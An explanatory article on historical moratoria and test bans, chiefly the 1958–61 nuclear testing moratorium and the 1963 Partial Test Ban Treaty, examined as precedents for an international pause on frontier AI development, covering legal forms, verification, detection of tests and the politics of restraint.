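# International moratoria and test bans as models for pausing frontier AI

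## What a moratorium is, and why advocates of an AI pause look to past ones

A moratorium is a halt to an activity that the participants intend as temporary, or at least leave open to review. It may be legally binding or only a promise. Since 1958 governments have agreed to similar halts on nuclear test explosions, commercial whaling, mining in Antarctica and human cloning. Some of these required governments to give up little. Nobody was mining Antarctica, for example, when the ban was agreed. In other cases, governments stopped doing something they were able to do and had strong reasons to continue. Those cases interest people who want to pause the development of the most capable AI models, because they suggest that states could do the same with AI. How much they show about AI depends on how each halt worked.

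The comparison became more practically relevant in 2026. On 4 June the AI company Anthropic suggested a global pause on building the most powerful systems, but warned that if one company stopped alone its rivals would race ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the United States government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing the field. The signatories assume that these tools don't exist yet. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts went further and demanded a moratorium, according to the headline of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI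 and other companies had made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, assessed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Sceptics also use the historical comparison. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing the AI race could prove harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

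### Halting an activity and banning a weapon

A test ban is an agreement not to carry out test explosions of nuclear weapons. The *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) forbids nuclear explosions in the air, in outer space and under water. It does not stop parties from owning, building or deploying nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, outlaws possession and requires its members to destroy their stocks.

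The difference affects both how a measure is policed and how long it lasts. An inspector enforcing a ban on possession has to find objects that can sit unnoticed in a warehouse, whereas a halt to an activity is broken when someone carries out the activity, and some activities are hard to hide. An explosion shakes the ground, but a laboratory can attempt to clone a human embryo without anyone outside the building noticing. A halt to an activity can also end quickly, because it leaves the means of resuming in place.

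An AI pause is an agreed halt to training models beyond a stated limit, or to both training and deploying them. Most proposals resemble a test ban in that they would leave existing models in use. Some go further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also restrict who may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, which brings it closer to a ban on possession.

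### Treaties, decisions, declarations and promises

The past halts took four legal forms. The most formal is the treaty, which the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Parties must perform a treaty in good faith once it is in force, but it creates no obligations for a state that has not consented. The Antarctic mining ban, for example, is Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol, an environmental agreement added to the Antarctic Treaty. The ban has no time limit, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*.

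A treaty can also create a body with the power to make rules, such as the International Whaling Commission. The Commission stopped commercial whaling by adding a paragraph to the schedule of catch limits attached to its founding convention, rather than by negotiating a new treaty. The paragraph, printed in *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, set commercial limits at zero from the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 season on the coasts, and committed the Commission to keep the decision under review.

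Declarations carry less legal weight. States often choose the word because they do not intend to create obligations, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, although some declarations do bind. The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* in 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Attempts at a binding treaty had already failed, according to UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning*. Britain and other countries that allowed the cloning of embryos for research said the vote would not affect work already under way, as Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reported.

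Finally, governments can promise unilaterally to stop, usually on condition that others do the same. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain halted nuclear tests this way in 1958. Such promises can be legally binding. In 1974 France announced, through a presidential communiqué, a press conference and several other statements, that it would end its atmospheric tests in the South Pacific. In the *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)*, the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to six, that these statements bound France, even though it had received nothing in return and no other state had accepted the promise. The judges relied on France's intention to be bound, which they inferred from its words and the circumstances. France gave up only atmospheric tests, since according to the communiqué its weapons programme had advanced far enough to move testing underground.

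By signing a treaty, a state signals that it is willing to proceed, but it normally isn't bound by the whole agreement. It consents to be bound later, by ratifying the treaty. In the meantime, it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join. The time between signing and ratifying allows a government to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present.

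A treaty enters into force when it starts to bind the states that have ratified it. Its text usually sets the condition for this. The 1963 treaty required ratification by its three original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. A longer list of required states lets more of them hold up the whole agreement, which is why the comprehensive test ban of 1996 has never entered into force.

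An opt-out lets a state belong to an agreement without accepting all of it. A state joining a treaty can make a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision as it applies to that state, if the treaty allows this. Members of the whaling convention can similarly opt out of new decisions by objecting within a set period. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the zero catch limits. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, but the limits still do not bind Norway or Russia, according to the notes to *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*.

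The 1963 treaty has unlimited duration, but any party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Exit is also a concern for AI agreements. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on the objectives of such agreements and how they might end, cites the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Russia's suspension of its participation in New START, a treaty limiting strategic nuclear arms.

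### What a pause would limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers produce such a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text, images and computer code for weeks or months. During the run, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. Developers then usually train the model further by rewarding it for completing tasks well.

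Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Engineers estimate the compute for the first and traditionally largest stage of training as roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

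Most proposals would set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A developer can calculate this amount before training starts, whereas a model's abilities become clear only afterward. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, and outsiders can try to track the chips, buildings and electricity supply it requires. But compute is only an indirect measure of the abilities people fear. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models each year.

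### The argument from past restraint

The idea of deliberately giving up a dangerous technology long predates the present AI boom. In a 2000 essay, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed "relinquishment", citing nuclear and biological arms control as precedent. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken*, published in Verfassungsblog in August 2022, takes up Joy's question and lists dozens of technologies that governments or inventors had delayed or dropped. These include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered.

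The argument reached more people worried about AI that December, when Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that this audience had dismissed slowing down without thinking about it, and she argued against the belief that any valuable technology will arrive whatever anyone does. Her counterexamples included nuclear energy, geoengineering, early experiments with recombinant DNA and human cloning. She guessed that each had substantial economic value and that concerns about safety or ethics had held it back. She also observed that countries had shown restraint in human reproductive technology without any explicit agreement among them. This supports her case, but it also makes it harder to credit the United Nations declaration with the absence of cloned people.

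She also questioned whether AI is an arms race, using a simple game in which two players each choose whether to build. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. She then changed the game so that building might destroy everything both players own. The table gives the payoffs for three levels of danger.

| | No chance of destruction | Even chance | Certain destruction |
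|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds | builder +9, other −10 | builder −1, other −10 | builder −11, other −10 |
| Both build | −1 each | −6 each | −11 each |

If there is no danger, each player does better by building, regardless of what the other does. If destruction is certain, neither has a reason to build. In the middle column, which applies on these payoffs when the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 percent, each does best by copying the other. Mutual restraint can then sustain itself, but only if each player believes the other is also holding back. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and the real thresholds could be far lower if the loss from extinction is much more than ten times the cost of building. A government that thinks the danger is negligible will see an ordinary arms race, so what governments believe about the risk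 may matter as much as the risk itself.

AI Impacts went on to study cases in more detail through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. By October 2023 the group had investigated three, listed in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. The group's main explanation for the restraint was social norms, especially where regulation backed them up.

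The group's biggest doubt about its own cases was whether anyone in particular could have captured that value. If the benefits of geoengineering would have spread across the world, perhaps nobody was very tempted to pursue it, but AI companies clearly expect to profit. Maas found other reasons for caution. The technologies that states abandoned often needed long development with no profitable product, had a single institution in charge, or aroused public aversion. He judged these features absent or weaker in AI.

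The historical record therefore supports only limited conclusions. A single well-documented case of states forgoing something valuable is enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens, but it doesn't show that restraint is likely. Critics also object that advocates choose cases that suit their argument. Maas replied that cases of restraint may instead be undercounted, because abandoned technologies leave few traces in historical memory. The record also doesn't show that slowing AI would be wise. Grace herself "could go either way" on near-term interventions, though she tentatively favored them, and mainly asked people to consider them.

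### Detectability and durability

None of the three cases AI Impacts investigated is an international agreement, which a pause among rival powers would require. Halts that states agreed to, or at least undertook in parallel, are closer precedents, and how useful each is as a model depends on its detectability and durability. Detectability is the chance that others notice a breach and identify who committed it in time to respond. Durability is how long states observe the halt, and how well it survives new technology, changes of government and the departure of members.

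*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. The paper's central claim is that such a pause holds only while each country can still respond to a secret advance by the other. Computing capacity keeps growing even if both sides comply, so a country that starts cheating late in the pause needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. Monitoring that gives enough warning in the first year might not give enough in the fifth. AI Impacts had earlier raised the more basic difficulty that outsiders can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine.

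The restrictions on nuclear testing, whaling, Antarctic mining and human cloning are useful to compare because they differ so much. Their legal forms range from bare promises to treaties. What states gave up also varied in value, from nuclear tests that the superpowers considered important to their security, to a whaling industry that mattered to a few countries, to Antarctic minerals that no one had begun to extract. The outcomes differ too. The Antarctic ban has held since the 1990s, while the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing broke down within three years.

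## The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

From November 1958 until September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out no known nuclear test explosions. The pause rested only on conditional promises while their diplomats in Geneva tried to negotiate a permanent ban.

The pressure to stop came largely from fallout, the radioactive debris that explosions in the air spread around the world. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test with the force of 15 million tons of TNT contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain still held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing if the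 other two did the same. It had finished a very large series of tests nine days earlier, and the United States was weeks away from starting one (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). President Eisenhower called the offer a "gimmick".

### What each government wanted

American diplomats suspected that Moscow saw a test ban as an easy way to keep other countries from building nuclear weapons, and as an excuse to refuse them to China. Britain did not want to stop testing until it had a sufficient arsenal of its own. Congress eased that problem in the summer of 1958 by letting the United States share more weapons information with its allies, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*, a guide to the State Department's published records.

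US officials disagreed about whether to stop testing. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a meeting in August 1958 at which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that a country that went on testing would lose its allies. He thought isolation was a greater danger than a massive atomic attack, as long as the United States could retaliate. Donald Quarles of the Defense Department would accept a halt only for explosions large enough to detect, because he assumed the Soviets would carry out any test that could not be detected. John McCone, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for nuclear weapons, wanted to develop warheads for missile defence and feared that a long halt would break up the laboratories' staff. He suggested limiting fallout instead, by allowing unlimited underground tests and capping the explosions above ground each year.

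Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, was the most persistent opponent of a ban. He compared enforcing one to policing bootleggers, who he thought had the advantage. The physicist Hans Bethe, who chaired a government panel on the question, thought a ban would favour the United States. Bethe and McCone both believed the country was ahead, but Bethe expected further testing by both sides to erode the lead, whereas McCone expected a halt to let the Soviets catch up. Eisenhower objected that the Commission's position offered nothing except an endless arms race.

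### The Conference of Experts

Eisenhower had proposed that scientists first work out whether anyone could police a ban. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with delegates from four Western and four communist countries. They readily agreed that instruments could detect explosions in the air by their sound, radio waves and debris, and explosions in the ocean by sound waves in the water. Underground tests were much harder to detect. If a bomb explodes deep enough for the rock to contain the debris, only seismic waves reveal the explosion, and earthquakes also produce seismic waves.

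The experts accepted one method of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move upward at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should first move downward. The method works only if several stations receive a signal clearly above background noise, and smaller explosions require more stations.

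The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) or more. Sir William Penney, who led the British delegation, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, plus ten ships. He expected this system to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system like this, although 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to search 40 to 80 square miles to investigate each of these, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*. The experts didn't settle who would send the inspectors. The West wanted every unidentified event to trigger an inspection, while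 the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case and each member to have a veto.

All of this relied on data from one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. McCone complained at the August meeting that the government was designing a detection system based on hypothetical conclusions.

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to withhold tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower, 1958). He would extend the halt a year at a time if an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were progressing. All three powers tested heavily before the talks were due to open on 31 October. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records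 that Eisenhower had already told Dulles in July that the Atomic Energy Commission should add any tests it really needed to its current series.

The United States and Britain stopped testing on schedule. According to *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a report from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the Soviet Union tested two more weapons in November. On 7 November, Eisenhower said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped. Under stricter rules, the moratorium might have collapsed in its first week.

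### Hardtack II and the big hole

The last American series before the halt, Hardtack II, included eight underground explosions, two of which gave seismologists enough data to judge the Geneva system. The results were discouraging because an explosion of a given size seemed to resemble a smaller earthquake than the experts had assumed, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The direction of the first ground movement was also harder to read. In January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the proposed network would reach 90 percent confidence only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then testified to Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be mistaken for five-kiloton explosions.

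Soviet delegates at first refused to consider the new data because, they said, the Americans had used the wrong type of seismometer. They later objected, with better reason, that fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two explosions were calibrated to measure their magnitude, and that the American averages included readings from distances of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, where the structure of the Earth's mantle weakens seismic waves. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 of the ambiguous earthquakes were in the Soviet Union and China, but by the early 1970s it was apparent that the true number was about zero. According to Burr and Montford, even Air Force scientists doubted the estimates, but the error took several years to find, partly because the work was so highly classified.

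Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised a different problem, which was that a large cavity could muffle an underground test. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out strong waves. If the same bomb goes off in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back undamaged. Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. *The effect of plasticity on decoupling of underground explosions* (Latter, Martinelli and colleagues, 1960) used a figure of about 70 cubic metres of space per ton of explosive force for full muffling. At that rate, a ten-kiloton test would need 700,000 cubic metres, or a sphere about 110 metres across.

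The theory was sound, but few people knew whether a government could use it. A panel led by the scientist Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction was more realistic. Project Cowboy tested the idea with ordinary explosives, setting off eight charges in two spherical cavities in a salt dome and nine packed tightly for comparison, according to *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions*. RAND's *Concealment of Underground Explosions* concluded from the results that a 300-fold reduction was still the best estimate, and that a 20-kiloton device could escape the Geneva network in a cavity no larger than some that already existed. Richards and Zavales think the same experiments point to a smaller reduction. They also describe how hard such cavities were to build. In 1962 American engineers planned one for an explosion of just 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million,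 but by 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun construction.

In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told him that a muffled 100-kiloton explosion might look like a half-kiloton one, and that about 1,715 seismic events of at least that size occurred on Soviet territory every year. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible. The Soviets asked why a country that was serious about a ban would spend money on ways to evade it.

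The two sides came closer to agreement in early 1960. The United States proposed to ban all tests except underground ones below a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted this limit in March, provided that everyone also refrained from smaller tests while scientists improved detection. They still had to agree on the number of inspections, which the leaders were to settle at a summit. But on 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed. In July the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its territory, but the United States wanted twenty.

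### Where a nuclear test begins

The promises of 1958 did not define how small an explosion had to be not to count as a test. This became a problem in June 1959, when two Los Alamos designers reported that some weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might not be safe. In these weapons, high explosive surrounds uranium or plutonium and compresses it until a chain reaction can grow. If an accident sets off the explosive at a single point, there should be no significant nuclear yield. The new calculations suggested that the yield depended on where the detonation started, and they cast doubt on the safety of four weapon systems that had become operational in 1958.

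Los Alamos proposed "hydronuclear" experiments. Each would use real high explosive, usually arranged as in a weapon, but far too little uranium or plutonium for a bomb-sized explosion. The first shot would contain too little nuclear material for any nuclear reaction to occur. The team would then add a little more with each shot until it detected a multiplying reaction, and stop below an agreed limit. It could use the results to estimate how the complete weapon would behave in an accident.

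McCone told Eisenhower that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. Eisenhower approved the experiments, and the message Los Alamos received described them as "not a nuclear weapon test". Los Alamos carried out 35, beginning on 12 January 1960, and Livermore carried out a smaller number in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos released nuclear energy equivalent to 0.4 pounds of high explosive.

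Thorn and Westervelt argue that none of these was a nuclear explosion, since the fission energy was far below that of the high explosive. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but the American government drew it alone and in secret, and the shots were too small for anyone outside to observe. The shots could contribute almost nothing to new designs, but they had some military value because they preserved skills that the laboratory needed when full testing resumed. On 7 August 1961, according to the Office of the Historian's *List of Documents*, President Kennedy approved raising the limit for laboratory experiments to one ton, about two thousand times McCone's limit of one pound. In the late 1970s, during negotiations on a comprehensive ban, American officials argued at length over the same boundary before choosing 100 pounds.

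### The end of the halt

As the first year ended, Governor Nelson Rockefeller of New York publicly called for underground tests, and the Defense Department pressed for them in private. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting* records that Christian Herter, who had succeeded Dulles, suggested continuing the halt week by week without a commitment. On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced a similar policy in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*. The United States would consider itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. He added that "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue, wording that covered the upcoming Los Alamos shots without disclosing them.

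France had not promised to stop testing, and on 13 February 1960 it exploded its first nuclear device, of 60 to 70 kilotons, in Algeria. Soviet negotiators later accused the United States of stalling so that France, its NATO ally, could continue the research.

Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, was reluctant to be the first to resume testing. A scientific panel told him that summer that testing was not urgent, but the military disagreed, and a crisis over West Berlin strengthened its case. By early August he was telling his National Security Council that the country should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", though he planned to wait until 1962 at the earliest. Khrushchev, also under pressure from his military, resumed first. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would test again, citing Berlin and the French tests, and exploded a weapon on 1 September. The White House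 (1961) called the announcement "atomic blackmail". On 30 October the Soviets set off the largest bomb ever tested. Estimates at the time put it at 58 megatons, though the usual figure today is about 50.

### Did the moratorium fail for want of verification?

The Soviet tests turned American officials against another halt without a treaty. A new panel under Bethe examined the test series and found that the Soviets had made sizeable gains, including more explosive force for a given weight. It concluded that they had done much of the preparatory research during the moratorium. The American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable during that time, in case the purchase looked like preparation for a test. They carried out a small underground test on 15 September but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. When talks reopened in November 1961, the American negotiator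 Arthur Dean ruled out any promise to stop testing before a treaty, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

There is good evidence that the Soviets secretly prepared to test, but it doesn't show that the Geneva network would have saved the moratorium. Preparing to test did not breach a promise not to test, and seismometers cannot detect design work. No one established that the Soviets had tested secretly during the halt. In August 1958 CIA director Allen Dulles passed on his agency's estimate that if the risk of being caught was substantial, the Soviets would either comply or find an excuse to denounce the agreement. They did the latter, even without the network. In 1962 the United States sought to address secret preparations by proposing that heads of state periodically declare that none were under way and that each side allow inspections of the other's declared test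 sites.

On a more favourable reading, the moratorium laid the groundwork for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The Geneva experts had established which tests were easy to detect from a distance, and Eisenhower proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere and the oceans as early as April 1959. The dispute over Hardtack II also led to more funding for seismology. The Berkner panel obtained many times the previous federal support of about $0.7 million a year, and some of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations.

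But these gains came mainly from the negotiations and the research they prompted. The halt helped to keep the talks alive, though they may not have needed it, since they resumed in 1962 while both superpowers were testing. More nuclear explosions took place that year than in any other. The resulting fallout, followed by the Cuban missile crisis, made a limited agreement more attractive, but Khrushchev did not accept one until July 1963. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, so it did not need the control posts or inspections that had stalled the Geneva talks.

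## The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated for almost five years over a complete ban on nuclear tests without reaching agreement. In July 1963, they agreed on a partial ban after only ten days of talks in Moscow. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. The banned tests spread the most fallout, and each government could watch for them without sending inspectors onto the others' territory.

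### Fallout in milk and teeth

The Castle Bravo explosion of 1954 was almost twice as powerful as its designers had expected, and it contaminated a Japanese fishing crew. A military analysis from that May, in Burr and Montford's collection, found that fallout from such a bomb could endanger human life across about 5,000 square miles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, people on a nearby atoll also suffered radiation sickness, and on another occasion radioactive rain from a Soviet hydrogen bomb test fell on Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that the tests damaged anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food.

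Strontium-90 is a radioactive product of nuclear fission that behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on pasture, passes through cows into milk, and lodges in the bones and teeth of children who drink the milk. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, Herman Kalckar, a biochemist at Johns Hopkins University, realized in 1958 that baby teeth could record this exposure. A tooth takes up strontium while it is forming and falls out years later, so researchers can collect it without hurting the child and estimate when the exposure occurred. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group in St. Louis, adopted the idea. Its booklet, *Baby Tooth Survey*, urged an immediate start because the teeth that children were then losing were irreplaceable evidence.

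Schools, churches, dentists and scout groups helped collect the teeth. Parents filled in a form, the child received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science", and Washington University's dental school measured the strontium. By 1970 the survey had gathered about 320,000 teeth. The results suggested that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*. Levels in St. Louis were higher than in most other American and Canadian areas studied.

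Alvarez and Mangano (2022) credit the survey with an important role in the treaty's ratification. The fiftyfold increase can't have contributed, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. The results available to the Senate came from children born in the mid-1950s or earlier. The survey also measured exposure rather than illness, and nobody followed the children to see whether they became sick (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*). Its influence probably came from showing parents that fallout had reached their own children.

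Later estimates suggest the parents had good reason to worry. *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing* cites a total radiation dose to the world's population of 30 million person-sieverts from all atmospheric tests, which is 50 times the figure for the Chernobyl accident. Burr and Montford report that a 2001 study by American health agencies tentatively attributed more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States to the tests of the 1950s.

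Opposition to testing entered electoral politics when Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1952 and 1956, came out strongly for a ban. The UN General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on the subject. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 34 American senators proposed in May 1963 that the United States offer the Soviets a partial ban, and stop testing in the atmosphere and the oceans even if the Soviets refused.

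### Three inspections or seven

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to try again. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that, with the crisis over, they could solve "a far simpler question", ending nuclear tests. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union had refused all inspections since November 1961, saying that the West wanted them only to send in "NATO spies". Khrushchev now offered two or three inspections a year, along with three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet territory.

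Khrushchev thought he was accepting an American figure, because Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had supposedly told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that Washington might settle for two to four inspections. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten, already lower than the earlier American figure of twelve to twenty. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, flatly denied having offered three. But he reported that Kuznetsov had reminded him of an earlier conversation in which Dean had spoken of a "small" number, and that vagueness may explain the misunderstanding.

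Dean also explained the American numbers. The United States wanted to inspect one in every five seismic events it could not identify from a distance. Soviet scientists had counted no more than 60 such events a year in their country, which would mean twelve inspections. American scientists had counted more, and Washington capped its demand at twenty inspections, enough for 100 events. By late 1962, research under Vela, the American programme on detecting nuclear tests, had shown that fewer Soviet earthquakes resembled explosions than experts had believed, so Dean could lower the demand to between eight and ten. He saw little deterrent value in a quota of two or three. He argued that the United States could never risk having no inspections left, so in practice it would be able to use only one.

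Khrushchev told Kennedy in January 1963 that inspections were unnecessary and that he was accepting a few only for the sake of an agreement. He did not see the quota as a scientific sample, so evidence about earthquakes was unlikely to make him accept more. He also hated the idea of foreigners looking around the Soviet Union. In his memoirs he wrote that inspectors would have discovered "that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy had offered to accept any reasonable security precautions while the inspectors were travelling.

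The U.S. State Department's *Todis 806 to Geneva, February 18* records that in February the United States lowered its demand to seven inspections a year, provided the Soviets accepted its procedures. Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiators to settle for five. The Soviets would not go above three, so the gap between the two governments was as small as two inspections a year.

A compromise on the number of inspections might still not have produced a treaty, because the two sides also disagreed about how much ground a team could search, who could serve on it, and which events would justify a visit. Khrushchev wanted to confine inspections to earthquake zones, whereas Kennedy thought a tremor in a place that rarely had earthquakes would be especially suspicious. Eastern bloc delegates at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the negotiating forum in Geneva, complained that the West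 was discussing technical details to avoid settling the quota. But the details mattered too, because an inspection that the host country could obstruct would be worth little.

The exact number of inspections did not matter for long. According to an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), its officials believed by July 1965 that detection had improved enough for three inspections a year to reveal as much as seven would have in 1963. By then the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, were unimpressed, arguing that nobody would know to ask for an inspection if a test was too small to notice.

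### Banning what outsiders could see

In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered the Soviets two draft treaties, one banning all tests and the other banning all except underground tests. The Soviets rejected both. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced in East Berlin that he would accept a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans.

Burr and Montford trace the change partly to a speech Kennedy gave on 10 June, which called for better relations with the Soviet Union. Khrushchev thought it the best by any president since Roosevelt. China may have mattered as well. The Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with its former ally, which was close to building a bomb, and Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as opponents of a popular treaty. Kennedy also hoped to restrain China, and told Harriman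 to find out whether the Soviets would consider joint action against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

Once the negotiators left out underground tests, they did not need inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) called the requirement for on-site verification "no longer applicable". In *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that the agreement prohibited "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police".

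American monitors had several ways to do this from outside the Soviet Union. The oldest was to collect debris. An explosion in the air produces radioactive particles that drift with the wind, and aircraft can catch them on filters. In 1949 an American plane flying between Alaska and Japan picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test, which Moscow had not announced. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* describes how scientists also found debris from the test in rainwater. Such particles can reveal much about the weapon that produced them. *Nuclear Fallout and US Weapons Policy, 1940-1964* (Lehman, 2016) reports that the Air Force's sampling and other techniques yielded remarkably accurate information about Soviet tests and plutonium stocks.

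Sound can reveal an explosion sooner than debris, which takes time to arrive. A large explosion in the atmosphere sends out pressure waves too low for people to hear, but sensitive instruments can record them far away. When the Soviet Union ended the moratorium on 1 September 1961, American acoustic sensors detected the explosion almost at once. Analysts had no seismic or electromagnetic data yet and could only guess that its force was about 150 kilotons. Sound also travels far through water, so hydroacoustic sensors (underwater microphones) can detect distant explosions in the ocean.

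Space was harder to monitor because an explosion there sends little sound or debris to the ground. The United States launched its first pair of Vela satellites on 16 October 1963, six days after the treaty came into force. They orbited about 60,000 miles up, on opposite sides of the Earth, with detectors for the X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons that a nuclear explosion releases. The fourth pair, launched in April 1967, was the first to carry downward-facing optical sensors to detect explosions in the atmosphere, according to Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023). Monitoring of the atmosphere therefore relied mainly on the older methods for more than three years.

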